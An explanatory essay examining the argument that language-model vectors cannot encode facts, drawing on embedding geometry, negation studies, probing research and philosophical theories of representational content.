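# Do language models represent facts about the world? "Trump won", "Trump lost" and the argument from vector direction

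## The argument from vector direction and what it could mean

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. It turns words into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and computes its predictions from them. Philosophers, linguists and engineers disagree about whether these vectors can represent facts about the world or only how people put words together. Each vector points in some direction in a many-dimensional space. One sceptical argument is that this direction can reflect how people use words but not what has happened.

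An engineer who posts as TequilaMockingbird gave a short version of the argument in July 2025 on The Motte, a discussion forum. The post, *Is your "AI Assistant" smarter than an Orangutan?*, argues that assistants such as Grok, Claude and Gemini are not intelligent. The point about vectors is one step in that argument, but it doesn't depend on the rest. The engineer's example is the 2024 US presidential election, which Donald Trump won. The engineer claims that the relevant vector would point the same way if Trump had lost.

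### The argument on The Motte

The engineer starts with a word such as "cat". Training gives the word a vector that records its relationship to the other words in the training data, and words with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. According to the engineer, adding the vectors for "carnivorous", "quadruped", "mammal" and "feline" gives a vector close to the one for "cat", and subtracting "legs" from "reptile" gives one close to "snake". The engineer calls the property behind these results "directionality".

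The engineer argues that getting a model to favor accuracy first requires a way to assess and encode truth, which is "bordering on mathematically impossible" when meanings are directions. Comparing two vectors may show that "true" and "false" are antonyms, but it won't show whether a given statement is true.

The engineer gives three examples. The first is that "Mary has 2 children", "Mary has 4 children" and "Mary has 1024 children" might as well be the same statement to a language model, because all positive integers point in much the same direction. The engineer also blames this for the difficulty that models have with counting. The second is that the sentence "Donald Trump is the 47th President of the United States" has the same direction whichever way the 2024 election went, so "directionality does not encode reality". The third is that a real court case and a fictitious one with identical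 details do not differ in direction.

The engineer concludes that if nothing in the vectors separates true from false, only human readers distinguish hallucinations (fluent but false output) from other output. On this view, a model that never hallucinated would generate no text and would amount to a more complicated search engine.

### Vectors for words

Judging any of this requires knowing something about where the vectors come from. Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English tokens are roughly whole words, but words in other languages are split into smaller pieces. In the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title by Einstein.

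The simplest way to give a word a vector is to count its neighbours. *Semantic Structure in Deep Learning* (Pavlick, 2022) describes this scheme. Each word in a vocabulary of $V$ words gets a list of $V$ numbers, and each number records how often a particular word appears nearby, say within two words on either side. Later methods, such as word2vec from 2013, produce much shorter lists. The individual numbers in these lists have no obvious meaning, but together they predict a word's neighbours well.

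Both kinds of list hold distributional information, which is information about which words occur with which others. Both rely on the assumption that words that occur with similar words have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a reader who has never seen the word "difficult" and comes across "a difficult decision" and a steep hill that was "difficult" to climb. If the reader has already seen "hard" used to describe decisions and steep hills, they can guess the meaning fairly easily. Vectors of this sort are called static word vectors because each word has one vector, which stays the same in every sentence.

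To compare the directions of two vectors, researchers usually compute their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which the engineer's post relies on. We calculate it by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Dividing by the two lengths removes the effect of length, so the result depends only on direction. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of 1, although the second is twice as long. The cosine similarity of (3, 4) and (4, −3) is 0.

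The crudest way to get a vector for a sentence is to add up the vectors of its words. Pavlick reports that in practice this did better than more elaborate schemes modelled on grammar. But addition ignores word order, so "Trump beat Harris" and "Harris beat Trump" get the same vector.

The vectors for the Mary sentences also nearly coincide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every word in them has a vector of length 1, that "2" and "4" have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and that all other pairs of words are at right angles. The two sentences share three of their four words. Their dot product is 3 + 0.8, each sentence vector has length 2, and their cosine similarity is 3.8/4, or 0.95. The engineer therefore has a strong case against a system that only adds up static word vectors, since it cannot even represent who beat whom.

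### Vectors inside a language model

A modern language model also begins by looking up a static vector for each token, but it then modifies those vectors. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2025) recommend picturing each token as having a running vector that every layer adds something to. Within a layer, a component called attention moves information from one token's vector into another's, and a second component processes each token's vector separately.

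A token's hidden state is its vector at a given layer. In a model that processes text from left to right, the hidden state depends on the token and everything before it. In Pavlick's example, "The black cat chased the brown cat", a static scheme uses the same vector for both occurrences of "cat". A language model computes a different vector for each because different text precedes them. For the same reason, "Trump beat Harris" and "Harris beat Trump" need not end in the same hidden state.

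The engineer's phrase "the directionality of the statement" does not refer to a single direction, because a model produces many vectors for each statement. The smallest version of Llama 2, a model that Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers, and each layer produces a hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers, for every token. A sentence of ten tokens therefore yields 320 hidden states. Researchers who want one vector per sentence have to choose a hidden state, often the one at the last token, or use a sentence embedding, a single vector that a network produces for a whole sentence for purposes such as search and comparison.

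Developers get these numbers by training the network to predict the next token. Jurafsky and Martin compare this to a game that the mathematician Claude Shannon devised around 1950, in which a player guesses a hidden text piece by piece and is told the right answer after each wrong guess. The network assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the network's weights, the stored numbers that govern its computations, to make that token more probable in that context. Meta used more than 15 trillion tokens to train its largest Llama 3.1 model this way. After this stage, developers usually train the model further to follow instructions, match people's preferences and solve problems with checkable answers.

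Many kinds of regularity in text can improve a model's predictions. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a text that breaks off after "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", where predicting the name Virginia Woolf lowers the error. They also point out that a model which often sees "The professor said that he" may come to link professors with men, and training rewards this in the same way as learning who wrote the book.

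The last step of the computation is short enough to write down, and it matters for the argument. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write $\lambda(x)$ for the vector that the model computes from the text so far, $x$, and $\gamma(y)$ for a vector that it stores for each candidate next word $y$. The probability of $y$ is then

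$$P(y\mid x)\propto \exp\big(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)\big).$$

Let $x$ be "The winner of the 2024 US presidential election was", and treat each surname as one token. Dividing one probability by the other gives

$$\frac{P(\text{Trump}\mid x)}{P(\text{Harris}\mid x)}=\exp\big(\lambda(x)\cdot[\gamma(\text{Trump})-\gamma(\text{Harris})]\big).$$

So the choice between the names depends on how far $\lambda(x)$ extends in the direction of the difference between the two names' vectors. The engineer uses "direction" for the way a whole vector points, while Park and colleagues use it for the line along which vectors differ when one feature changes and the rest stay the same. For example, the step from "king" to "queen" runs parallel to the step from "man" to "woman".

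The two senses are not equivalent, as an example with two-number vectors shows. Suppose two contexts have the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the vector for "Trump" minus the vector for "Harris" is (0, 2). The contexts have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but "Trump" is about seven times as probable as "Harris" in the first and about one-seventh as probable in the second.

Park and colleagues give another reason to be cautious about cosine similarity inside a model. In the toy case, if we multiply the second number of every context vector by ten and divide the second number of every word vector by ten, all the dot products stay the same, and so do the predictions. But the contexts become (10, 10) and (10, −10), and their cosine similarity drops from 0.98 to 0. Park and colleagues prove that the predictions stay the same under any invertible linear change to the word vectors, as long as the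 context vectors are changed in a way that cancels it out in the dot products. The training objective depends only on the predicted probabilities, so it doesn't determine which coordinates are right. Park and colleagues therefore propose a different measure, under which features that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, are at right angles.

### Two replies from the thread

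Several commenters on The Motte objected that the engineer had misdescribed how language models work. According to the post, a language model only turns words into mathematics, and the assistants that people use add an "interface layer", a second algorithm that works out the most probable next word. A commenter who trains such models for a living answered that there is no second algorithm. The language model itself takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. An assistant adds a rule for choosing among the probable tokens and some formatting that marks whose turn it is to speak. On this account, 2, 4 and 1024 are separate outputs, each with its own probability, and 1024 is the least probable number of children for Mary to have.

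The engineer stood by the main point, replying that vector embedding did not disappear with the systems of 2013 and that transformers use vector arithmetic throughout. The engineer also said that the Mary example illustrates a common kind of failure, and denied having meant that 2 and 1024 are literally indistinguishable.

The commenters are right about the architecture. By Jurafsky and Martin's definition and the formula above, a language model itself predicts the next word, with no separate layer to do it. But this correction does not fully answer the argument, because hidden states are vectors too. A careful sceptic can give up the claims about the interface layer and static word vectors and still fairly ask how the direction of a hidden state could depend on who won an election, since the network computes hidden states from text and from weights trained on earlier text.

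A commenter replying to *Is your "AI Assistant" smarter than an Orangutan?* raised the other main objection, which answers that challenge more directly. The commenter granted that training data is not reality itself, but added that no learned representation is, including the models of the world in human brains. If the training text consistently calls Trump the 47th president, the language model will predict text that does the same.

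This seems correct but incomplete. Hardly anyone watched the votes being counted, and most people who know the result learned it from a screen or a newspaper. Their memory of the result is not the result either. It matters whether that memory depends reliably on the event, and one can ask the same of a model. The sceptic still has a point, because people can sometimes check a claim by looking out of the window, as one of the engineer's critics in the thread conceded. A model that learns only from text has no such check during training, and that text mixes reports with fiction, lies and mistakes.

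### Three claims in one

The exchange is difficult partly because different examples from the engineer support different claims. There are at least three claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

The Mary example suggests a similarity reading, on which opposite or incompatible statements get nearly the same vector, so the model cannot distinguish them. This reading compares two or more sentences about the same world. In the election case, the sentences would be "Trump won the 2024 election" and "Trump lost the 2024 election" (with the year, since "Trump won" has no settled truth value without one). The engineer's own description of word vectors does not quite fit this reading, because if a dot product can show that "true" and "false" are antonyms, it should do the same for "won" and "lost". Evidence for or against the similarity reading could come from measuring how close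 the vectors for such pairs are and testing whether the remaining difference changes the model's later predictions.

As the engineer wrote it, the Trump example has one sentence and two possible worlds. This gives the invariance reading, in which a statement gets the same vector whether it is true or false. This must hold for a finished model, because once developers stop changing the weights, the same text produces the same vectors whatever happens in the world. Some sameness is also desirable, since the sentence makes the same claim in both worlds and only its truth differs.

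The more interesting version of the invariance reading lets the training vary. If Trump had lost in 2024, newspapers and encyclopaedias would have carried different text from that November on, and a model trained on them would have had different weights. On this version, the sentence about the 47th president would still have got the same vector. Experiments that train otherwise identical models on texts reporting different facts would provide evidence for or against this version.

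On the no-truth-marker reading, nothing inside the model separates statements it should accept from ones it should reject. The engineer's remark about needing a way to encode truth suggests this reading, and so does the court case, although the wording of that example makes the point too easy. If two case reports agree in every detail, even a lawyer would have to look the case up to tell which report is invented. A fairer test would give an invented case to a model whose training text covered many real ones, and check whether its hidden states show any sign that the case is invented. The commenter who brought up brains assumed they would, and expected that adding a suitable "falsehood" vector would reverse the model's prediction.

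The evidence for or against this reading comes from probes and interventions. Probes are simple classifiers that researchers train to read a property, such as truth, from hidden states. In interventions, researchers change a hidden state and see whether the output changes as predicted.

The toy case above shows how one reading can be true while another is false. Its two contexts are nearly parallel, so the first half of the similarity reading holds, but the small difference between them decides which name the model predicts. A model could also place "Trump won the 2024 election" far from "Trump lost the 2024 election" because the words differ, and contain nothing that marks either one as the sentence to accept. Or a model could have a marker that matches its training text. That would refute the no-truth-marker reading for that text, but the marker would still mislead the model wherever the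 text is wrong.

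## How close opposite statements lie in vector space

Opposite statements generally do get nearly the same vector with static word vectors and many sentence embeddings. According to the similarity reading, this means the model cannot tell them apart. That usually doesn't follow, although the conclusion is correct for one crude kind of vector and for some software that people rely on.

### Words that fill the same slots

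"Won" and "lost" fit into the same sentences. Either can go between "Trump" and "the election", or before "by two points". A method that learns from neighbouring words will therefore give them similar vectors. *Beyond Distributional Hypothesis* (Jang, Mtumbuka and Lukasiewicz, 2022) makes this point with "boy" and "girl", which can both be the subject of a sentence about cuddling a teddy bear. It adds that a negated sentence has almost the same context as the original.

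Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu (2016), in *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction*, tested how well cosine similarity separates synonyms from antonyms. They trained static word vectors on about 14.5 billion tokens of web text and measured the separation by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen synonym pair has a higher cosine similarity than a randomly chosen antonym pair. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect measure gives 1. Ordinary vectors scored between 0.64 and 0.66, depending on the part of speech.

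The contexts of opposites do differ slightly, though. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, "conception" occurs with "formal" and its synonyms but not with "informal", "rumor" does the reverse, and "issue" occurs with both. They used dictionaries of synonyms and antonyms to make the training sensitive to such differences, and the AUC rose to 0.90 for adjectives, 0.81 for verbs and 0.72 for nouns. A sceptic can fairly object that people compiled the dictionaries, and that ordinary training on text had separated synonym pairs from antonym pairs poorly.

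The engineer is right about averaged word vectors, the only case where opposite statements can have identical vectors. Averaging ignores word order, as summing does, so "Trump beat Biden" and "Biden beat Trump" have a cosine similarity of exactly 1.

The identity doesn't hold for "Trump won the 2024 election" and "Trump lost the 2024 election". Their averages differ slightly, by one fifth of the difference between the vectors for "won" and "lost".

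### Negation in sentence embeddings

Modern sentence embeddings come from transformers, so word order can affect them, but they still place many opposites close together. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and with a plain negation. Human raters had given the paraphrase a similarity of 0.96 out of 1. Across nine embedding models, the original sentence's cosine similarity was 0.82 to 0.95 with the paraphrase and 0.93 to 0.97 with the negation. Eight of the models placed the negation closer than the paraphrase, and the ninth placed them equally close.

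Cao then ran the comparison on a large set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. A program negated the first sentence of each pair, and Cao checked whether the original sentence was closer to its negation or to its partner. When people had rated the partner as nearly unrelated (0 to 0.2), the negation was closer in 99.27% of cases. This isn't much of a mistake, because a sentence and its negation, such as "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white", are at least about the same thing.

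The pairs that people rated between 0.8 and 1 are more revealing because the partner is close to a true paraphrase. The embeddings placed the paraphrase closer than the contradiction in 77.25% of cases, so the contradiction was closer almost one time in four. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the split was close to even. A rating of 0.6 meant that two texts were roughly equivalent but differed in some important information. The embeddings place a negation about as close to the original as a text of that kind, which is reasonable for sorting texts by topic but bad for checking claims.

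*It Is Not Easy To Detect Paraphrases* (Vahtola, Creutz and Tiedemann, 2022) introduced a harder test, SemAntoNeg, whose 3,152 items combine negation with opposites. For the input "I'm guilty", the options are "I'm innocent", "I'm not guilty" and "I'm not innocent". A model passes if its embedding of "I'm not innocent" is closest to that of the input. For that to happen, the shift from adding "not" must partly cancel the shift from replacing "guilty" with "innocent". Guessing would score 33.3%.

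The most downloaded model in a popular library of embedding models scored 1.9%, which is so far below chance that it must have consistently picked the wrong answer. Vahtola and colleagues examined the errors of low-scoring models and found that these models tended to pick the sentence that shared the most words with the input, which is usually the one that only adds or removes "not".

But the best of the 114 models scored 93.6%. Its developers had trained it on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. High and low scorers both turn a sentence into one vector, and the test compares those vectors by cosine similarity. So a model can give "I'm not innocent" and "I'm guilty" vectors with similar directions if its training rewards this. The training of most embedding models has done little to reward it. Vahtola and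 colleagues suggest that models mainly learn synonyms from paraphrase collections, while inference data contain more negation.

Cao asked whether the ordinary embeddings already contained the missing information. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per dimension, so one can calculate how much each dimension helps to prefer a paraphrase over a negation. For a text $T$, its paraphrase $P$ and its negation $N$, the contribution of dimension $k$ is

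$$v_k=\frac{t_k\,p_k}{\lVert T\rVert\,\lVert P\rVert}-\frac{t_k\,n_k}{\lVert T\rVert\,\lVert N\rVert}.$$

Cao averaged this over a set of training examples and rescaled the averages so that the largest was 1. Cao then gave each dimension a weight proportional to $e^{a\bar v_k}$, where $\bar v_k$ is the rescaled average and $a$ sets how strongly the weights favour the helpful dimensions. The embedding model was unchanged. Multiplying each number in a vector by a fixed positive weight can't add information about the sentence, so any improvement must come from information already in the vector.

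| Embedding models | Test | Source of the weights | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight general-purpose models | Paraphrase or negation | Rated sentence pairs | 77.3% | 81.9% |
| Same eight | SemAntoNeg | Rated sentence pairs | 58.6% | 61.0% |
| Same eight | SemAntoNeg | 1,000 SemAntoNeg items | 59.2% | 75.2% |
| Three built on large language models | SemAntoNeg | 1,000 SemAntoNeg items | 65.1% | 77.0% |

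The most impressive result is in the third row, where re-weighting removed about two fifths of the errors, and 200 items were enough for most of the gain. The best model built on a large language model went from 81.8% to about 87.5%. The second row is a reason for some caution, because weights learned from simple uses of "not" helped little when the test mixed negation with opposites. Vahtola and colleagues had also warned that a system trained on their items can easily overfit because the items are so regular. The vectors contained the information, but Cao needed labelled examples of the right kind to find it.

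Comparing negations with paraphrases has another problem. People usually negate a sentence by adding or changing a word or two, but they paraphrase it by replacing many of its words. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured this on short software and clinical instructions. An original and its reversal shared about 72% of all the words that appeared in either, while an original and its full restatement shared about 6%. A comparison like the one with the polar bears therefore partly measures how many words two sentences share.

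When Frias left this imbalance in shared words in place, reversing an instruction moved its embedding less than rewording it in all 180 comparisons. When Frias held the number of shared words constant, reversing moved it more in 29 of 36 comparisons. The two best of nine embedding set-ups then separated reversals from paraphrases with AUCs between 0.79 and 0.90, while some others scored near chance. The sets had only ten pairs per condition and one annotator, but the results suggest that part of the apparent insensitivity to negation comes from how people build the tests.

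### What a high cosine similarity leaves out

In the earlier toy case, two nearly parallel contexts led to opposite predictions. A similar pair shows why cosine similarity misses such a difference. Suppose that a sentence in which Trump wins gets the vector (10, 0.5) and one in which Trump loses gets (10, −0.5). The first number stands for everything that the sentences share, such as their topic and grammar. Their cosine similarity is

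$$\frac{10\cdot 10+0.5\cdot(-0.5)}{10^2+0.5^2}=\frac{99.75}{100.25}\approx 0.995.$$

A search tool that uses cosine similarity would treat these sentences as near duplicates, because larger numbers affect the score more and the first number in each vector is much larger than the second. Yet checking only whether the second number is positive separates them perfectly.

Subtracting the mean of the two vectors, (10, 0), leaves (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5). Their cosine similarity drops from almost 1 to −1 only because we moved the origin. Any two different vectors point in opposite directions once we subtract their midpoint, so the example shows that cosine similarity depends on the choice of origin, not that the sentences mean opposite things.

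A better test uses more sentences. Suppose that sentences about winning and losing a different election have the vectors (12, 0.5) and (12, −0.5). The mean of all four vectors is (11, 0). After we subtract it, the two sentences about the first election become (−1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), and their cosine similarity falls from 0.995 to 0.6. The two winning sentences become (−1, 0.5) and (1, 0.5), with a cosine similarity of −0.6. Cosine similarity therefore still groups the sentences by election rather than by result, even though the sign of the second number gives the result for all four.

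Real embeddings contain something like that second number. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports how "not" shifts embeddings in the text half of models that match pictures with captions. The shift is the embedding of "not" plus a concept, minus the embedding of the concept alone. It was about 31% as long as the embedding itself, and shifts for different concepts had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, so "not" pushed in a fairly consistent direction. Two vectors of equal length whose difference is 31% of that length have a cosine similarity of about 0.95. Negation can therefore have a substantial and regular effect and still produce a figure like the one Cao found for the polar bears.

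A low cosine similarity can mislead too. In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) studied BERT and three related models, an older family that reads a whole sentence at once. They made sentence vectors in several ways, including averaging the token vectors and taking the vector of a special token that stands for the whole sentence. In Electra, these two vectors were almost at right angles for the same sentence, yet simple classifiers did about equally well with either on tests of word forms, grammar and meaning. In RoBERTa, the two vectors were close together, but the classifiers' results on the tests differed greatly depending on which one they used.

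Cosine similarity helps predict which texts a system will confuse if it ranks them by cosine similarity. It is a poor guide to what information a vector contains, because another component can extract information from the same vector along a single direction or by weighting its entries differently. The layers of a language model routinely do this when they multiply hidden states by learned weights, and they rarely need to compare two whole sentences by their angle.

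### Opposites inside generative models

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, used both methods on three text-generating models, the largest being Llama 3.1 8B. They took 1,000 word pairs for each of several relations from WordNet, a dictionary database, and added 1,000 unrelated pairs. They put each pair into short neutral prompts such as "Consider A and B together" and averaged the hidden states over the prompt. Then they trained a linear probe at each layer to classify the relation and tested it on words left out of its training data.

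Antonymy was the easiest relation for the probe to identify. In Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy peaked at 0.98 for antonyms and 0.74 for synonyms, the hardest relation. Cosine similarity was nearly the same for antonym and synonym pairs in the middle layers, and only a slight difference returned at the last layer. Diera and Scherp call cosine similarity "a poor diagnostic of relational encoding".

Diera and Scherp also intervened on the hidden states. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, to find the features most useful for recognising each relation. Adding the antonym features to hidden states for unrelated words raised the share that the probe labelled as antonyms by 79 percentage points. Removing them from real antonym pairs made the probe drop the correct label in 62% of cases. But they measured the effect only on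 the probe, and don't claim that the features change which words the model predicts.

The probe's 0.98 and the flat cosine similarities are also not fully comparable. The probe was given prompts that contained both words, so attention could combine information from the two, whereas the cosine similarities were measured on words without the prompts. Many English opposites also differ only by a prefix, like "formal" and "informal", and a probe could detect that.

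A stricter test of the same model found far less. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026; a different Cao from the polar-bear study) took nouns from ordinary sentences and never paired two from the same sentence. Their probe predicted the relation between two words from their separate final-layer vectors, $e_w$ and $e_v$, using a score of the form $e_w^{\top}W_r e_v$, where $W_r$ is a matrix learned for each relation $r$. They reported the probe's F1, which combines the share of its guesses that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, minus the F1 of a probe on random vectors. Antonymy scored only 0.15 in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.16 for static word vectors.

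This test had only 137 pairs of opposite word senses among half a million unrelated pairs, so a low score isn't surprising. But both results could easily be right. When two opposites appear in the same prompt, Llama 3.1 8B can compute that they are opposites, and a probe can read the answer. The vectors it gives to "day" in one text and "night" in another may still not show that relation. The similarity reading depends on a case between these two, because "Trump won" and "Trump lost" would normally occur in separate texts, and the model has to continue each one correctly without comparing them.

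Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, wrote 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They took the hidden state at the end of the phrase that "not" applies to (here, "an amphibian") and looked for a direction that separated the plain prompts from the negated ones. By the fourth of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier could tell the two apart almost perfectly on prompts it had not been trained on.

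This alone might only mean that a trace of the word "not" had reached the next few tokens, so Zhou and colleagues also checked the models' predictions. Each pair of prompts had one answer that fitted the plain version, such as "frog", and one that fitted the negated version. In six models, inserting "not" shifted the odds towards the second answer in 95% to 98% of cases. They also looked at what the middle layers add to the hidden state when the network processes a negated phrase. These additions made "solid" more likely for "not gas" and "America" more likely for "not in Asia". They found signs of such a constructed opposite in more than 80% of the prompts.

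The shift often wasn't large enough. The same models preferred the right answer on only 45% to 58% of the negated prompts. Zhou and colleagues traced much of the trouble to attention in later layers. The models had registered the negation, but this attention overrode it by favouring words that usually go with the phrase, with or without "not". Switching this attention off raised accuracy on negated prompts to between 64% and 69%. Newer models also fail often. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that 37% to 71% of answers stayed the same after negation.

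This counts against the similarity reading for sentences that differ by "not". Zhou and colleagues did not test pairs such as "won" and "lost", but these should be easier to tell apart, if anything, because the model starts with a different vector for each word.

Sentences that swap the roles of two people give the sceptic better evidence. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) started from 94 sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author". They compared each with a passive version that describes the same event ("the author was saved by the lawyer") and an active version that swaps the roles ("the author saved the lawyer"). If hidden states mainly reflected the event, the passive version should be closer to the original than the swapped version is.

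In four models, including the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, similarity depended on the grammar rather than the event, whereas people's similarity ratings reflected who played which role in the event. Denning and colleagues also searched for subsets of the numbers in the hidden states that carried the roles and found little evidence of any. This suggests that the information was faint or missing in the hidden states they searched, so the problem may not lie only in using cosine similarity as the measure.

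But some of the models' attention heads, the separate units within a layer's attention, reliably tracked who acted on whom in both active and passive sentences. The hidden states came from the end of the sentence, usually at the full stop, where knowing who acted on whom may do little to help predict the next word. The models were also small or old by current standards, and had been trained only to predict words. So this result shows that learning to predict words does not always make the difference between "Trump beat Biden" and "Biden beat Trump" prominent in a hidden state. It does not show that the two sentences have identical hidden states, as they have identical averaged word vectors.

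### Where the sceptic is right in practice

Many AI products do compare whole sentences by cosine similarity, and the engineer's complaint applies to them. In retrieval-augmented generation, a common design, a program turns a question and a store of documents into embeddings, finds the documents closest to the question and passes them to a language model. A search for "Trump won the 2024 election" can easily return a page that says Trump lost. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) cites this use of embeddings as a reason to retrain embedding models on examples of negation and hedging.

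For search alone, this may be harmless or even useful. Someone checking a claim wants to see the pages that deny it, and the language model that receives them can read the words. For the same reason, Cao would apply the new weights only to tasks that depend on negation and keep the ordinary embeddings for sorting by topic. The closeness causes problems when a system relies on the similarity score instead of reading the text.

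Frias audited software with this flaw. It was meant to detect when a rewritten instruction no longer meant the same as the original, and it raised an alarm if the cosine similarity between the two fell below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it caught none of them, because the lowest similarity was 0.832. One rewrite changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for participants with chest tightness, and its similarity to the original was 0.9608. Altered quantities were among the changes that the similarity score handled worst, which supports the engineer's point about Mary's children for this kind of system.

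Frias found similar problems in standard, ready-made components. One component marks an answer as correct if its embedding is close enough to that of a reference answer. It accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the embedding model. Another removes documents as redundant if their embeddings nearly match. In 20% to 90% of cases, it removed the contradictory document. If one report says that a candidate won and another says that the candidate lost, a filter like this can delete one before they reach the language model.

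## What it would take to represent a fact

Even if a model can tell opposite statements apart, its vector for the sentence in the engineer's presidential example would be the same whether Trump had won or lost. Whether this matters depends on what it takes for anything, including a brain, to represent a fact. Philosophers disagree about that, and their theories lead to different conclusions about whether language models do.

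### Content and truth

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* defines content as what someone says, thinks, believes or hopes for. The content of "Trump won the 2024 election" is that Trump won it. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) treats a content as a set of possible worlds, which is one way to make this exact. Let $C$ be the set of all worlds in which Trump wins in 2024, and let $w$ be the actual world. The sentence is true if $w\in C$ and false otherwise. If Harris had won, $w$ would have been a different world, but $C$ would have been the same set.

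Ordinary representations also keep their content when the facts change. In November 1948 the *Chicago Daily Tribune* printed the headline "Dewey Defeats Truman" after an election that Truman won. The ink and the meaning would have been the same if Dewey had won. Similarly, someone who went to bed early on election night in 2024, convinced that Trump had won, would have had the same thought if he had lost. Both the headline and the thought are still about who won an election. A headline can be wrong only because its meaning doesn't change to fit the result.

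The election result should affect whether someone accepts the sentence "Trump won", not what it means. So the sentence's vector could still represent something even though it stays the same whoever wins. A sceptic needs a further argument, either that a model's hidden states have no content or that the model takes no stance on the content they have.

The engineer's argument can be improved with the idea of information. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe a definition by the philosopher Fred Dretske, on which a state carries the information that $p$ only if, given the state and suitable background conditions, the probability of $p$ is 1. Looser definitions require only that the state makes $p$ more probable. Let $h$ be the hidden state that a finished model computes when a user types "Trump won the 2024 election". If the user would have typed this whatever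 the result, then

$$P(\text{Trump won}\mid h)=P(\text{Trump won}),$$

and $h$ carries no information about the result on either definition. The engineer is right about that.

But on Dretske's theory, a state represents $p$ if it carried the information that $p$ towards the end of a learning period. After that, the same state can occur when $p$ is false, and then it misrepresents. People can also understand sentences that have never been true, such as "Napoleon won at Waterloo", because they know the words and how to combine them. For a language model, then, it matters whether training connected its states for "Trump" and "won" to Trump and to winning.

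A useful test of whether something represents is whether it can be wrong. A map is wrong if it shows a bridge that a flood has swept away. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke from a stage machine isn't false. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2026) holds that a good theory of content for neural networks has to explain how error is possible, and that it should also separate content from mere correlation and help predict what happens when someone intervenes on a network's states.

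### The octopus and the telegraph

The best-known argument that language models lack content comes from a 2020 paper by the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Alexander Koller, and is retold by Williams (2025) in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus that knows no English listens in and learns which signals tend to occur in which contexts. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the castaways in the other's place. Its replies seem sensible, but the octopus has never encountered a coconut and cannot connect the signal "coconut" to one. Bender and Koller think a model trained only on text is in the same position. If a castaway wired that Trump had won,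 the octopus could send a fitting reply without knowing what an election is.

As Williams points out, Bender and Koller were asking whether models understand language, which isn't quite the same as whether their internal states represent anything. The octopus story is also most persuasive if causal contact with a thing is the only way to represent it. Both sides agree that the octopus has never handled a coconut, but they dispute whether it needs to in order to represent one.

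Coelho Mollo and Millière think that indirect contact is enough. They distinguish five things that people call "grounding" and argue that the important one here is referential grounding, the connection between a representation and what it represents. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees on this point, despite arguing that the problem of grounding a model's vectors remains unsolved. Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions. A state must carry information about something in the world, possibly through a long chain of causes, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because carrying that information helped the system persist or reproduce.

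On the first condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that models learn from text written by people who live in the world. Most people's knowledge of quarks and ancient cities also comes from books, diagrams and other people. Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that a model that depends on people's words for everything differs substantially from an animal.

Williams doubts that correlation with words is enough to represent a fact. Even if a model's states correlate with the word "coconut", people often use the word when there is no coconut nearby, for example in plans, lies and stories. The sentence "Trump won" is, on its own, an especially poor sign that he did. People wrote it in forecasts before the 2024 vote, and many wrote it about the 2020 election, which he lost. Any reliable connection to the event would have to come from the larger pattern of reports, corrections and denials in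 the training text.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument for the second condition is about fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers fine-tune chatbots for accuracy, among other things, and whether an answer is accurate depends on how the world is. If an internal state survives this training because it helps the model give true answers, it has the function of carrying the relevant information, and it can fail at that function. On this account, a state in a fine-tuned chatbot can represent that Trump won the 2024 election, and would misrepresent the result if he had lost. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that text prediction alone may be enough in narrow domains such as board games.

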